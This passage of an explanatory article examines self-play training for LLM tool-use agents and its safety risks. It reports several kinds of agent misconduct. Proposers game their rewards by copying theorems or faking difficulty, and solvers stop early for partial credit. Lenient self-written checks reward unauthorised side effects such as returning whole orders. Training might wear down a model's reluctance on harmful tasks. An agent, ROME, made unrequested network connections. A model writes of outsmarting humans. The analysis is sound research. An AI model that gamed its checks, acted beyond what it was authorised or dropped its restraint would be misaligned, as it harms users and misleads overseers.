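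The rollouts suggest this is because the original model's main difficulties were specific to each environment, and training mostly taught it to get around them. In Calculation, for example, the hotel-booking tool rejects a call unless each value comes with its name, so the model has to write `location="D"` instead of `"D"`. In customer service, the agent has to ask for an email address and postcode before it can look up an account. Both lessons are useful, but knowing one tool's input format doesn't help the model find a page on a website.

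The joint model's results show that one small model can learn all four sets of quirks with little loss. They don't show how a trained model would do in an environment it had never practised in, because all four were in its training data. PAE's original experiments did include such a test. The agent's success rate rose from 9.1% to 16.3% on 85 websites it had not practised on. Those sites all use the same few actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling, so a habit learned on one is likely to be useful on another. The four 2025 environments have different tools and much less in common.

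Llama-3.1-8B improved itself in the narrow sense that it generated all of its own training tasks and rollouts, with no stronger model to copy. The results don't show an agent becoming more capable in general and then using its new ability to improve further, because the improved model never wrote the next set of tasks and what it learned was largely local. Zhou and colleagues describe general agentic skill as an open problem and acknowledge that their models struggle even with simple bookings and returns. They also warn that similar methods might one day produce superhuman abilities in stronger models, but they trained only one size of model, so their experiments can't show whether the gains would grow with scale.

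Learning that doesn't make an agent better at other work can still matter for safety, because an agent trained as a shop assistant could carry a bad habit into a real shop.

Later results suggest that gains can be broader when the environments vary as well as the tasks. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter model wrote new environments throughout training and improved by 5.7 and 13.9 points on two separate tool-use benchmarks. Unlike the Self-Challenging Agent, *SPADE* also rewards the model for the environments it designs.

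## Systems that also train the task proposer

The proposer in the Self-Challenging Agent is frozen, so it keeps writing the same kinds of task no matter how much the solver improves. Later systems train the proposer too, usually by rewarding it for tasks that the solver completes only some of the time. Researchers first made this work with coding puzzles, where running a program determines the correct answer. Tool-use tasks need another way to determine success, and the later systems differ mainly in how they do this.

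### Absolute Zero and its coding puzzles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model both to write small coding puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle comes from a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. Take a program that puts the letters of a word in alphabetical order and drops repeats, so that "banana" becomes "abn". It can give rise to three types of puzzle:

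- In *deduction*, the solver gets the program and "banana" and has to predict "abn".
- In *abduction*, it gets the program and "abn" and has to find an input that produces it. "Nab" in lower case would do as well as "banana".
- In *induction*, it gets some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. The check uses further pairs that the solver hasn't seen, so a program that merely lists the examples fails.

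For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and a Python executor runs the program to get the output. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and adds new inputs and the description, and the executor again produces the outputs. The executor rejects any program that crashes, returns nothing, uses packages that could damage the machine, or gives different results on two runs. It also grades the solver's answers. In abduction, it runs the program on the solver's input and compares the output with the original.

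The proposer therefore doesn't decide whether an answer is correct. A self-challenging agent, by contrast, can write an instruction to make a lamp green and a check that passes only if the lamp is white. This mismatch can't happen in deduction and abduction, because the program itself is the question. Only induction relies on a description in words. Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on that description, although the solver also has the examples.

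The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the share of correct answers over several attempts, the *learnability reward* is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one that the solver gets right in six. It receives a penalty for a proposal that fails the executor's tests. The reward is highest for the hardest puzzles that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

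Training started from a single example, a program that returns its own input. A 7-billion-parameter coding model then improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although this training used only code. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of its kind, which had trained on problems people had selected.

### From puzzles to tools

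*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues), *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues) and SPADE (Liu, Yu and colleagues) all applied the idea to tool use in 2026.

| System | What the proposer writes | What decides success | What earns the proposer most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-R0 | A request, a menu of tools and the correct tool call | Comparison with that call | A solve rate between 25% and 75% |
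| Dr. Zero | A question and a short answer, found by searching | Exact match with that answer | One correct attempt out of five |
| SPADE | A whole environment, with tools, data, instructions and checks | The checks in the environment's code | A solve rate between 40% and 60%, and a hint that helps a lot |

The tools in Tool-R0 exist only as descriptions. The solver reads a request, such as one to book a flight and a hotel, and must produce the same tool calls that the proposer wrote. Since no tools run, the proposer's reward has to encourage consistency in other ways. The proposer earns points if the tool is one of those available, if the call includes every required detail, and if each value in the call also appears in the request. The last rule would penalize the faulty thermostat task from the simulated shop, whose example solution contained an order number that the customer never gave.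 The solver also rates how well the call fits the request, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Tool-R0 penalises extra calls, too. One extra call cuts the solver's accuracy reward by a fifth, so a solver that made the right exchange but also cancelled an order would still keep most of that reward. This training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five tool-calling benchmarks from 24.9% to 47.8%. The best of four models trained on existing curated data reached 46.1%.

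In Dr. Zero, the proposer starts from a document, searches Wikipedia for connected facts, and writes a question that may take several searches to answer. If $k$ of the solver's $n$ attempts succeed, the proposer's reward is $(n-k)/(n-1)$, or zero if all or none do. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 32.6% on seven question-answering benchmarks, against 32.7% for one trained on human-written questions. The 7-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower than its counterpart, 37.2% against 38.4%, and a third round of training made it worse.

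Yue and colleagues also tried a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. The average score across seven benchmarks dropped from 30.4% to 29.5%, which they take as support for rewarding harder questions. But the whole drop came from one benchmark, and the alternative reward did very slightly better on the other six combined, so the experiment is weak evidence about which difficulty is best.

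SPADE is closer to the simulated shop than Dr. Zero, whose solver only reads, or Tool-R0, whose solver only writes down tool calls. SPADE's proposer, which Liu, Yu and colleagues call the Environment Designer, writes the tools, a database that the tools can change, and three to five user requests. The solver receives the requests one at a time. A separate check for each request inspects the database, and the solver earns a reward only if it passes every check. Automatic tests confirm that the code runs and resets properly, and a language model confirms that each success criterion can be met with at least one of the tools.

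SPADE's proposer also writes a hint, which in a tool-use environment is a step-by-step plan. The solver tries the environment with and without the hint. If it averages 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without, the 0.35 difference suggests that there is something to learn. The difference is small if the solver has already mastered the environment or if the environment is impossible. This difference makes up 40% of the proposer's reward, and the other 60% depends on the solve rate.

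On τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark with the simulated shop, SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 49.0% to 52.6%, the smallest of its three tool-use gains. The best evidence that changing the environments matters comes from a separate experiment with reasoning games. A fixed set of games written by the same model raised its average on held-out benchmarks by 1.2 points, compared with 8.1 for SPADE. However, SPADE's proposer also had outside documents and a memory of earlier games, so training the proposer can't explain the whole difference.

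### How Explorer-Zero builds a task

Explorer-Zero, which Liu, Belli and colleagues published in October 2026, trains a proposer in environments that people built. They used AppWorld, the simulated world of everyday applications, and two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). The proposer and the solver start as copies of the same model and then train separately, taking turns.

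The proposer first explores the environment, then declares a task that looks possible and carries it out. As it works, it can mark a completed step as a subtask, and the program saves the state of the environment each time. When the proposer finishes, it submits a final description of the task and the program saves the final state.

In an early run in AppWorld, the proposer created one item in a to-do list and made that the task. In a later run, it logged in to a music application, looked through the user's liked songs and playlists, created a playlist, and added four songs. It marked logging in, looking through the music and creating the playlist as subtasks. The final task specified the playlist's title and the four songs.

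The program then resets the environment and gives the solver only the description. It checks the result by comparing the solver's changes with the proposer's. The model doesn't write a verification function, so it can't write a faulty one. The task must also be possible because the proposer has already done it, as with Alice's goals in asymmetric self-play. However, the description can still leave out something the solver needs, and the comparison can miss some changes. In AppWorld, for instance, it covers only applications that the proposer changed and the task mentions.

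A simple filter removes tasks that have no final description, that repeat a subtask, or that name an application or object the proposer never dealt with. In AppWorld, the share of proposals that passed rose from about 45% to about 80% during training.

A solver that completes the task earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtasks it completed at any point, so reaching two of four saved states earns 0.5.

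This partial credit lets a solver earn the full reward of 1 without finishing the task, as Liu, Belli and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The final state isn't one of the subtasks, so a solver can complete every subtask and then stop. In the music example, the last subtask ended with an empty playlist, so a solver that stopped there without adding any songs would earn as much as one that finished the job. The reward formula can produce this false positive even if all the saved states are correct. This could teach a solver to stop early, but it doesn't inflate the published scores, which come from the benchmarks' own tests.

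### Choosing the difficulty and rewarding partial progress

Explorer-Zero estimates the solve rate $\hat p$ from eight attempts and gives the proposer a difficulty reward of

$$R^{\text{difficulty}} = 1 - |2\hat p - 1|.$$

Only complete success counts towards $\hat p$. The table compares this reward with the difficulty rewards in three of the other systems, assuming eight attempts in each case.

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | Dr. Zero | Tool-R0 | Explorer-Zero |
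|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's proposer receives the most reward for a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts. Explorer-Zero's proposer receives four times as much reward for a task that the solver completes in half its attempts as for one it completes once in eight. A very hard task may stay useful for longer as the solver improves, but a low solve rate can also mean that the task is faulty and the solver passed by luck. This problem matters less in Absolute Zero, where the executor guarantees that the answers are correct.

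Explorer-Zero discourages very hard tasks less than the table suggests. Its proposer also earns 0.3 for every distinct subtask and 0.3 for every type of action it uses, which in AppWorld means every application. Three subtasks across two applications add 1.5 to the reward, while the difficulty reward is at most 1. The proposer keeps these bonuses even if the solver always fails.

Difficulty also affects how often all the attempts in a GRPO group receive the same reward, which leaves the solver nothing to learn from. Liu, Belli and colleagues call this *reward collapse*. If the solver has a 10% chance of completing a task and makes eight attempts, with a reward of 0 or 1, about 43% of groups collapse, almost always because all eight attempts fail ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$). Larger groups collapse less often but take more compute. At a solve rate of 1%, a group needs at least 299 attempts to bring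 the probability of collapse below 5%.

Partial credit lets the solver learn from failed attempts. Suppose the same task has two subtasks, and a failed attempt is equally likely to complete one of them or neither. Each attempt then has a 45% chance of scoring 0, a 45% chance of scoring 0.5 and a 10% chance of scoring 1. The probability that all eight attempts get the same score is about $2 \times 0.45^8$, or 0.3%. The improvement depends on how varied the failures are. If nine in ten failed attempts complete neither subtask, that probability is still about 19%.

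In AppWorld, about 22% of the solver's attempts earned nothing by the end of training with subtasks, compared with 39% without them.

### How Explorer-Zero compares with other training

Liu, Belli and colleagues compared Explorer-Zero with training on human-made tasks and with two other self-play methods, the Self-Challenging Agent and R-Zero. R-Zero trains a proposer to write reasoning problems and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The table shows the share of test tasks each model completed and the model's size in billions of parameters.

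| Training | ALFWorld (4B) | ScienceWorld (4B) | AppWorld (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14% | 7.03% | 25.15% |
| R-Zero | 24.28% | 24.76% | 47.32% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.40% | 35.69% | 51.93% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07% | 42.92% | 59.67% |
| Human-made tasks | 95.71% | 49.63% | 62.65% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.57% | 63.26% | 69.20% |

Explorer-Zero beat both rivals in all three environments. In AppWorld, it came within three points of training on human-made tasks, but it was further behind in the other two. Training with Explorer-Zero first and then on human-made tasks gave the best results, although the extra training may explain part of that gain.

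The Explorer-Zero paper uses its own implementations of both rival methods, and R-Zero needed considerable adaptation. The adapted version treats the most common final state among the solver's attempts as the correct one. This is unreliable when most attempts fail, so R-Zero's low scores may be due more to this way of choosing the correct state than to training a proposer. The comparison with the Self-Challenging Agent is fairer because that method was designed for tool use. Even so, each score is an average over repeated tests, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

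Another experiment suggests that partial credit produced most of Explorer-Zero's lead. In AppWorld, the model scored 29.46% with a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring. It scored 45.83% with an exploring proposer but no subtasks, still below the 51.93% for the Self-Challenging Agent, whose proposer is frozen. In ScienceWorld, the version without subtasks also scored below the Self-Challenging Agent, at 24.70%. Adding subtasks raised the scores to 59.67% in AppWorld and 42.92% in ScienceWorld. Since subtasks change both the tasks and the solver's reward, the experiment doesn't separate those two effects. It also has no version with subtasks and a frozen proposer.

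### How much training the proposer adds

Freezing the proposer in other systems provides a more direct test. When Acikgoz and colleagues did this in Tool-R0, the model's average gain shrank by 6.2 points, from a total of 23.0. When Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did the same with their tool-calling system in *Skill Self-Play*, the gain shrank by 2.1 points, from a total of 6.5. In both cases, practice on tasks from a frozen proposer still produced at least two-thirds of the improvement.

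Training the proposer seems to contribute even less in Absolute Zero. *CompassPlay* (2026) includes a control run of that system in which the same model wrote and solved the puzzles but earned rewards only for solving them. It averaged 55.0% on coding and 48.0% on mathematics. When the model also earned the learnability reward for writing puzzles, it averaged 56.9% and 47.7% over three runs. Rewarding the proposer therefore added about two points on coding and nothing on mathematics, though one control run is too few to be sure.

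It also isn't clear whether the same model should both propose and solve tasks. In Tool-R0, sharing parameters between the two roles cut the average score to 30.4%, far below the score with a frozen proposer. Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that separate parameters are essential. But Absolute Zero and SPADE each use one set of parameters for both roles and still improve. Both systems scale the two roles' rewards separately, which may prevent one role's training from disrupting the other's.

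### How trained proposers go wrong

Without outside guidance, proposers tend to repeat a few templates. Yue and colleagues adapted two earlier self-play methods to web search, examined 500 questions from each, and found that between 93% and 96% needed only a single fact. In SPADE, a diversity score that runs from near 0 to 1 was 0.68 when the proposer received passages from outside documents and 0.04 when it did not. At 0.04, a hundred environments offer about as much variety as four completely different ones. The range of tasks from Explorer-Zero's proposer also narrowed. Its later AppWorld tasks had more interdependent steps, but the share that involved several applications fell from 27% to 18%.

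These systems don't use human-written tasks, but they still rely mostly on human-written material or human decisions for variety. SPADE and Dr. Zero supply the proposer with documents. Removing the starting document from Dr. Zero lowered its average score from 30.4% to 24.5%. Dr. Zero's prompts also fix how many questions of each length the proposer should write, and Tool-R0's prompts specify the subject, the number of tools and the number of calls.

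Ill-posed tasks are a harder problem, because the proposer's reward can encourage them. In most of these systems, the proposer gets no difficulty reward for a task that is impossible (a solve rate of 0) or one whose check accepts anything (a solve rate of 1). But suppose Maria has bought two desk lamps, the instruction says only "return my desk lamp", and the check expects the black one. A solver that guesses will be right half the time, and Explorer-Zero's formula gives its highest reward at that solve rate. A check that the solver can fool in half its attempts earns the same reward. That reward disappears only once the solver has learned the trick and the solve rate has risen.

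Huang and colleagues use the same formula and warn that it leads proposers to fake difficulty with ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. Their system therefore gives no difficulty reward unless the task passes a validity filter. One condition is that the solver's most common answer over ten attempts must match the proposer's. This would catch many ambiguous tasks, but not all. If the solver were equally likely to choose either of two lamps, it would still choose the black one in a majority of the ten attempts about 38% of the time. The filter also discards sound tasks on which the solver usually makes the same mistake.

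Skill Self-Play tries to prevent bad tasks as well as remove them. It gives the proposer *skills*, which are reusable packages of rules, hints, examples and validation code for one type of task, and revises these skills during training. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.2% to 66.7% on tool-calling benchmarks, compared with 64.1% for self-play without skills. Skills made a much larger difference for Ministral-3-8B, which went from 20.7% to 63.6% with them and only to 20.8% without them. That model could hardly write a valid task unaided, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Much of its improvement with skills probably came from learning the required format for a tool call, which was its main weakness at the start.

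Even a well-posed task at the right level of difficulty may not be worth practising. Two tasks with the same solve rate can exercise different skills, and a reward based on the solve rate treats them as equal. CompassPlay instead estimates whether practising a task would help with a chosen set of reference problems. It calculates the gradient $g(x)$ of the solver's error on a verified solution to task $x$, and the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ of its error on the reference solutions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

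$$r(x) = \frac{\langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

The reward is close to 1 if a small training step on the task would also reduce the error on the reference problems, around 0 if the step would make no difference, and negative if the step would increase it. Tasks that the solver always or never completes don't qualify.

In Absolute Zero's setting, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, average scores with this reward were 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with the learnability reward. It also needed about a third more computing time, and with equal computing time its lead was about 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. The experiment supports the claim that difficulty is an incomplete measure of a task's value, but the better measure depended on problems and solutions that people had written.

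A second experiment in *CompassPlay*, on proving mathematical theorems, used no outside reference problems. The proposer was shown a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a new one, with the existing proof as the reference. The proposer learned to repeat the theorem it was shown, which was the surest way to match the reference. After 75 rounds, 96% of its eligible theorems were close copies of the ones it had seen, and a later audit found that many differed only in their variable names. The share of close copies had fallen below 1% under a plain difficulty reward. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty almost eliminated the copying. The proof checker worked correctly throughout, because a proof of a copied theorem is still valid. The proposer was exploiting its own reward, which a frozen proposer doesn't have.

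## Three answers on whether tool tasks are riskier than puzzles

The table compares a puzzle from Absolute Zero, in which the solver predicts what a program returns, with a Code-as-Task in the simulated shop.

| | Self-set coding puzzle | Self-set tool task |
|---|---|---|
| Does the state persist? | No. The program runs and returns an output. | Yes. Each tool call can change the database until the next reset. |
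| Who decides what counts as correct? | The Python executor, by running the program | The proposer, by writing the verification function |
| What does the check miss? | How the solver reached its answer | How the solver reached the final state, and any record the function doesn't read |
| Who could a similar mistake affect in real use? | Someone who relies on the answer | Customers, the shop, and anyone else whose records the agent can change |
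| Does the proposer itself act? | Only by writing code, which the executor runs | Yes. It uses the shop's tools while looking for a task. |

The most important difference is what determines the correct answer. In the puzzle, running the program gives the answer, so the proposer can't attach a wrong one, though it can still write a pointless program.

A shop instruction has no answer of this kind, so in Code-as-Task the model decides what counts as following it. In one task that Zhou and colleagues give as an example of high quality, a customer called Olivia wants to return a skateboard and receive the refund through PayPal. The verification function checks that the first item on the order's return list is the skateboard and that the refund goes to the right account. It doesn't check the list's length, so a solver that returned everything in the order could pass if the skateboard came first.

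Human-written checks also have gaps. *τ-bench*'s whole-database check would catch the extra returns, but as *A Matter of TASTE* points out, a check on the final state doesn't cover the steps the agent took to reach it. *τ-bench* can also check individual actions and messages, but most of its tasks don't count those checks toward the main reward. The database check would miss an assistant reading one customer's address out to another, because that leaves the database unchanged.

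Comparing tool tasks with puzzles combines two differences that don't always occur together: whether the solver's actions change anything, and whether the model judges its own work. In Tool-R0, Acikgoz and colleagues have the solver write a tool call that never runs, so a tool task need not involve acting. R-Zero's model doesn't act either, but it judges its own reasoning problems by taking the most common answer as correct. In Explorer-Zero, the solver does change the applications, but a program compares its changes with the proposer's. The Self-Challenging Agent's shop tasks and SPADE's tool-use environments combine acting with a check that the model wrote. Puzzles can involve actions too. Zhao and colleagues run the proposer's programs on a real machine, which is why they bar some packages.

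### The case that tool tasks are riskier

Nobody seems to have argued in full that self-set tool tasks are riskier than self-set puzzles. The argument here combines points from several papers: that a tool-using agent's errors are actions, that checks miss side effects, and that practice makes an agent more ready to act.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, come closest to making the point about actions. They study systems that change their own parameters, memory, tools or workflow, and call it *misevolution* when such changes have harmful results. They argue that because agents can carry out real tasks, a flaw in any of these parts can cause "tangible harm". They add that when an agent generates its own training data, developers have less chance to control that data or mix in examples of safe behaviour.

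However, Shao and colleagues compare systems that change with models that stay the same, not tool tasks with puzzles. One of the systems that became less safe in their tests was Absolute Zero, which trains only on puzzles. The puzzle-trained and tool-using systems they tested were also built on different models and mostly evaluated on different safety benchmarks, so the results can't show which kind of task is riskier.

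Their point about real tasks concerns what an agent can do in use, which depends on the tools its developer connects, not the tasks it trained on. A model trained on puzzles can work in a shop too. The Self-Challenging Agent acts by writing Python, and Absolute Zero's puzzles are practice in Python, so training on them might even make a model a better shop assistant. The argument therefore works only if bad habits from tool tasks carry over to real tools more readily than bad habits from puzzles do. This is plausible when the simulated tools closely resemble the real ones, but less so otherwise, because Zhou and colleagues found that their agent mostly learned the quirks of each environment.

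There is better evidence that checks miss side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 leading models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares the agent's changes with that list. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the agent also made a change the user hadn't authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel only one.

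About three-quarters of these cases came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two have the same subject. The agent should have asked which one the user meant, but the scoring counts every run on such a task as meeting the goal. Without the ambiguous tasks, the figure falls to 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often a check on the goal alone would pass a run with an unauthorised change. It doesn't measure how much harm the changes would do.

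A check that overlooks side effects won't necessarily teach an agent to cause them. That depends on whether they help the agent pass. Suppose that on one task a share $q$ of rollouts include a side effect. These pass with probability $p_s$, and the other rollouts pass with probability $p_c$. Among the successful rollouts, which become the training examples, the share with the side effect is

$$q' = \frac{q\,p_s}{q\,p_s + (1-q)\,p_c}.$$

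If the side effect does not affect the chance of passing, then $p_s = p_c$ and $q' = q$. A model that learned to reproduce its training examples exactly would then cause side effects as often as before.

Sometimes, though, doing too much is the easiest way to pass. Suppose Olivia's order contains four items and the instruction doesn't make clear which one to return, but the check accepts any return list that includes the skateboard. A solver that picks one item at random passes a quarter of the time, while a solver that returns everything always passes. If 5% of the original rollouts return everything, those rollouts make up about 17% of the passing rollouts used for training. If the model then returns everything at that rate and is trained again on its new passing rollouts, the share rises to 46% after the second round and 77% after the third. The main version of the Self-Challenging Agent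 trains for only one round, which would limit the damage. Puzzles have no direct equivalent, because a solver that predicts an output can't change anything else.

The remaining step in the argument is that practice makes an agent more ready to act. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave web agents notes distilled from earlier, harmless tasks and then asked them to do harmful ones. The success rate of harmful requests to GPT-4o rose from 37% to 51%. With extra instructions of the same length instead, it was 38%, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause. The researchers think the rate rose because the notes describe how to get things done and not when to hold back. But they changed only the agent's memory, not its parameters, so the result only suggests that training might have a similar effect. They also didn't try notes from puzzles,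 so it doesn't show that tool tasks are riskier.

Code-as-Task has a similar bias in the shop. Each task's example solution consists of calls that modify the database, so no task requires the agent to turn a customer down. The airline scores are also weak evidence about restraint, because some of the no-action tasks that Zhou and colleagues removed may have called for a refusal. Puzzles don't reward refusal either, but a solver rarely has a reason to refuse one.

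### The case that the danger is self-chosen training

The main danger may come from a learner choosing its own training, whatever the subject, rather than from its use of tools. A user called alapmi raised this possibility in May 2025, soon after Absolute Zero appeared, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI safety. Training on feedback from people or other models usually assumes a fixed environment, and developers steer the model through its rewards. In Absolute Zero, alapmi wrote, the task generator "is part of the agent". This raises the questions of how researchers should think about a learner that expands its own range of tasks, and whether existing safety proposals, such as having models debate each other, would still work or the proposer would need constraints of its own.

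That was only a question. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) give more of the argument in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*. They attribute the risk to a closed feedback loop, where early errors can influence later tasks, answers and rewards. This can happen without tools. For example, if a system treats its most common answer as correct, training strengthens any mistake that most of its attempts share. Training could strengthen unsafe reasoning in the same way when nobody supervises the steps between the question and the answer.

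Their example of unsafe reasoning comes from Absolute Zero. While working on a puzzle, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the method wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and reported several similar cases. They also acknowledged that they hadn't addressed how to manage a self-improving system safely. However, writing such a sentence isn't a harmful act, and it is weak evidence about self-play unless we know how often the same model wrote such things before training.

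A reply to alapmi on LessWrong suggests a more specific risk of self-chosen training: the proposer might come across tasks that are hard because the solver finds them distasteful, and the solver might learn to overcome its reluctance. Absolute Zero's learnability reward would allow this. If the solver refuses a task in six of eight attempts and completes it in two, the solve rate is 25% and the proposer earns 0.75. Training also rewards the solver for the two attempts in which it complied.

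This remains a hypothesis, and it depends on a proposer that earns rewards. The Self-Challenging Agent's frozen proposer would have no incentive to look for such tasks, although it might write some by chance. A model also has much more to object to in using a tool that sends emails or deletes records than in predicting a program's output. So even if the same process can occur in both kinds of training, it could do more harm in tool tasks.

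The worry about closed loops also depends on whether errors can enter the loop and stay there. In Absolute Zero's prediction puzzles, the executor rejects a wrong answer even if every attempt produces it. Self-chosen puzzles with a reliable check should therefore be safer in this respect than self-chosen tasks that the model marks itself. Yu and colleagues also list risks from outside the loop, such as poisoned documents, manipulated judges and false tool outputs. An agent that browses websites is more exposed to these than one that solves Python puzzles. Their paper as a whole therefore gives some support to the view that tools increase the risk.

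Another LessWrong reply argues that the problem comes from learning from a reward signal instead of from human data, regardless of who chooses the tasks. If this is right, a model trained on human-written tasks with the same kind of reward should develop similar faults. To show that letting a model choose its own tasks adds danger, an experiment would have to keep the reward the same and change only who writes the tasks.

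In Zhao and colleagues' own test of Absolute Zero, training the proposer raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score by only 1.4 points. But it could affect safety more than test scores, because a few unusual tasks might change what a model will do without changing how well it does mathematics.

A further reply is that an AI with this much control over its training is indeed a serious problem, and that people would mostly be left with controlling its access to the physical world. This makes tools important again, because limiting what a model can do matters more when developers can't be sure what it has learned.

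### The case that present risk is small

A more reassuring answer is that current agents are too weak to do much harm, and that working in an environment that a program can reset keeps their mistakes away from real people. Zhou and colleagues support the first claim in their paper's broader-impact statement. They call their models' performance "inadequate" even on simple tasks and are concerned about stronger future models instead. They ask for research on aligning such models with human values and on preserving those values as the models improve themselves.

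The one-paragraph statement doesn't discuss side effects, compare tools with puzzles, or claim that resetting the database makes training safe, so that part of the case is again a reconstruction. Because a program resets the shop's database, a mistaken exchange harms no customer. The environment also exposes some of the model's errors, such as invented orders. Zhao and colleagues make a related argument about code, that feedback from a real environment helps prevent the reward hacking seen with neural judges. On this view, a tool task could be safer than a puzzle that the model marks by a vote among its own answers.

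A weak agent is less able to carry out a long harmful plan, but it can still cause accidents. Most of the Self-Challenging Agent's attempts in the shop still failed after training, and in some of those failures it may have changed the wrong order. The agent is harmless mainly because no shop would use it, and that protection disappears as agents improve. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, published 16 months after the Self-Challenging Agent, the 11 models met the goal in about 86% of runs on unambiguous tasks. This doesn't show that self-set training made them capable, but a developer who applied such training to models this strong couldn't assume they would be too weak to use.

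Resetting the environment also has limits. It restores the database but not the model's parameters, so a habit of returning whole orders would survive. Customers of a real shop would complain about unwanted returns, but in training the program erases the change before the next rollout, so the agent gets no signal that it made a mistake unless the check covers it.

The environment must also be properly isolated, which shouldn't be taken for granted. During training, an agent called ROME made network connections nobody had asked for. Some proposals also go beyond environments that a program can reset. Zhao and colleagues suggest extending Absolute Zero to the web, simulated worlds or "even the real world", where it may be impossible to undo an agent's actions.

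The reassuring answer is therefore convincing for the 2025 experiment, which used a small model and simulated customers, but much less so for self-set tool tasks in general, because the answer depends on how strong the model is and where the model acts.

### What would settle the disagreement

The three answers are partly compatible. Someone could believe both that self-chosen training is the main long-term danger and that a small shop assistant in a simulator is harmless. But the answers suggest different results for an experiment that none of these papers reports. Researchers could train copies of one model on self-set puzzles, self-set tool tasks and human-written tasks of both kinds, then give every copy the same tools and count the harmful actions.

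If tool tasks are the problem, the copies that trained on them should do worse than the copies that trained on puzzles. If self-choice is the problem, both self-set groups should do worse than the groups with human-written tasks. If present risk is small, the differences should be slight. Until someone runs such an experiment, the disagreement depends on three narrower questions of fact:

- **How reliable are the checks that agents write?** If they often reward an agent for doing more than the customer asked, the case against tool tasks is strong, and resetting the environment won't remove the habit. If they rarely do, tool tasks look more like puzzles with trustworthy answers.
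- **Does training on self-made tasks weaken safe behaviour?** A similar loss after puzzles and tool tasks would count against blaming tools. It would count in favour of blaming self-choice only if training on human-written tasks did less damage.
- **Do agents take unrequested actions while they are training?** If they do, and the actions reach systems outside the environment, some of the harm can come before anyone puts the agent to use. A reset would not undo it.

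## Can checks written by the agent be trusted?

Rewarding a failed rollout usually does more damage in training than rejecting a successful one, so the case against self-set tool tasks depends on how often an agent's own checks pass rollouts that should fail. Zhou and colleagues tested this in the simulated shop by reading rollouts and comparing the reward with what the agent had done.

### What the hand-labelled rollouts show

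The study compared four ways of making Retail tasks, all with Llama-3.1-8B as the proposer. The first was PAE, the earlier method in which a prompted model judges success. The other three added the parts of Code-as-Task step by step. For each method, the team took 50 tasks and 50 rollouts, and one member read every rollout and decided whether the reward was right.

| What the proposer writes | Tasks that survive the filter | Main fault |
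|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (PAE) | No code to test | Vague or impossible requests |
| Instruction and check | 47.7% | Impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist |
| Instruction, check and example solution | 9.5% | Checks that are too lenient |
| All of these and three failure cases | 5.2% | Instructions that leave out necessary details |

Asking for a check in code was only slightly better than PAE, because many tasks were still impossible. Requiring the example solution to pass the check removed many of these tasks, so there were far fewer false negatives. But false positives increased, and some of the remaining checks returned success even if the agent did nothing.

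Only about one in five tasks with a runnable check also had an example solution that passed (9.5 ÷ 47.7 ≈ 0.20). A check that accepts everything passes this filter whenever the solution runs, so such checks could be up to five times as common after the filter as before it. This is a rough estimate, since the two survival rates may come from separate batches of tasks.

Adding the failure cases removed nearly half of the remaining tasks, and the labeller then found no false positives in 50 rollouts. This is a good result for such a simple filter, but 50 is a small sample. The probability of seeing no false positives in 50 independent rollouts is $(1-p)^{50}$, where $p$ is the true false-positive rate. This probability is still about 5% when $p$ is 5.8%, so the result is compatible with a true rate that high.

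The uncertainty is greater for rewarded rollouts, which are the only ones that can be false positives and the only ones the model trains on in self-improvement. If 10 of the 50 rollouts earned a reward, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true rate of 26%, because the chance of finding none at that rate is $0.74^{10}$, or about 5%. The number of rewarded rollouts may well have been small, since the untrained model passed only 9% of its attempts at the benchmark's own Retail tasks.

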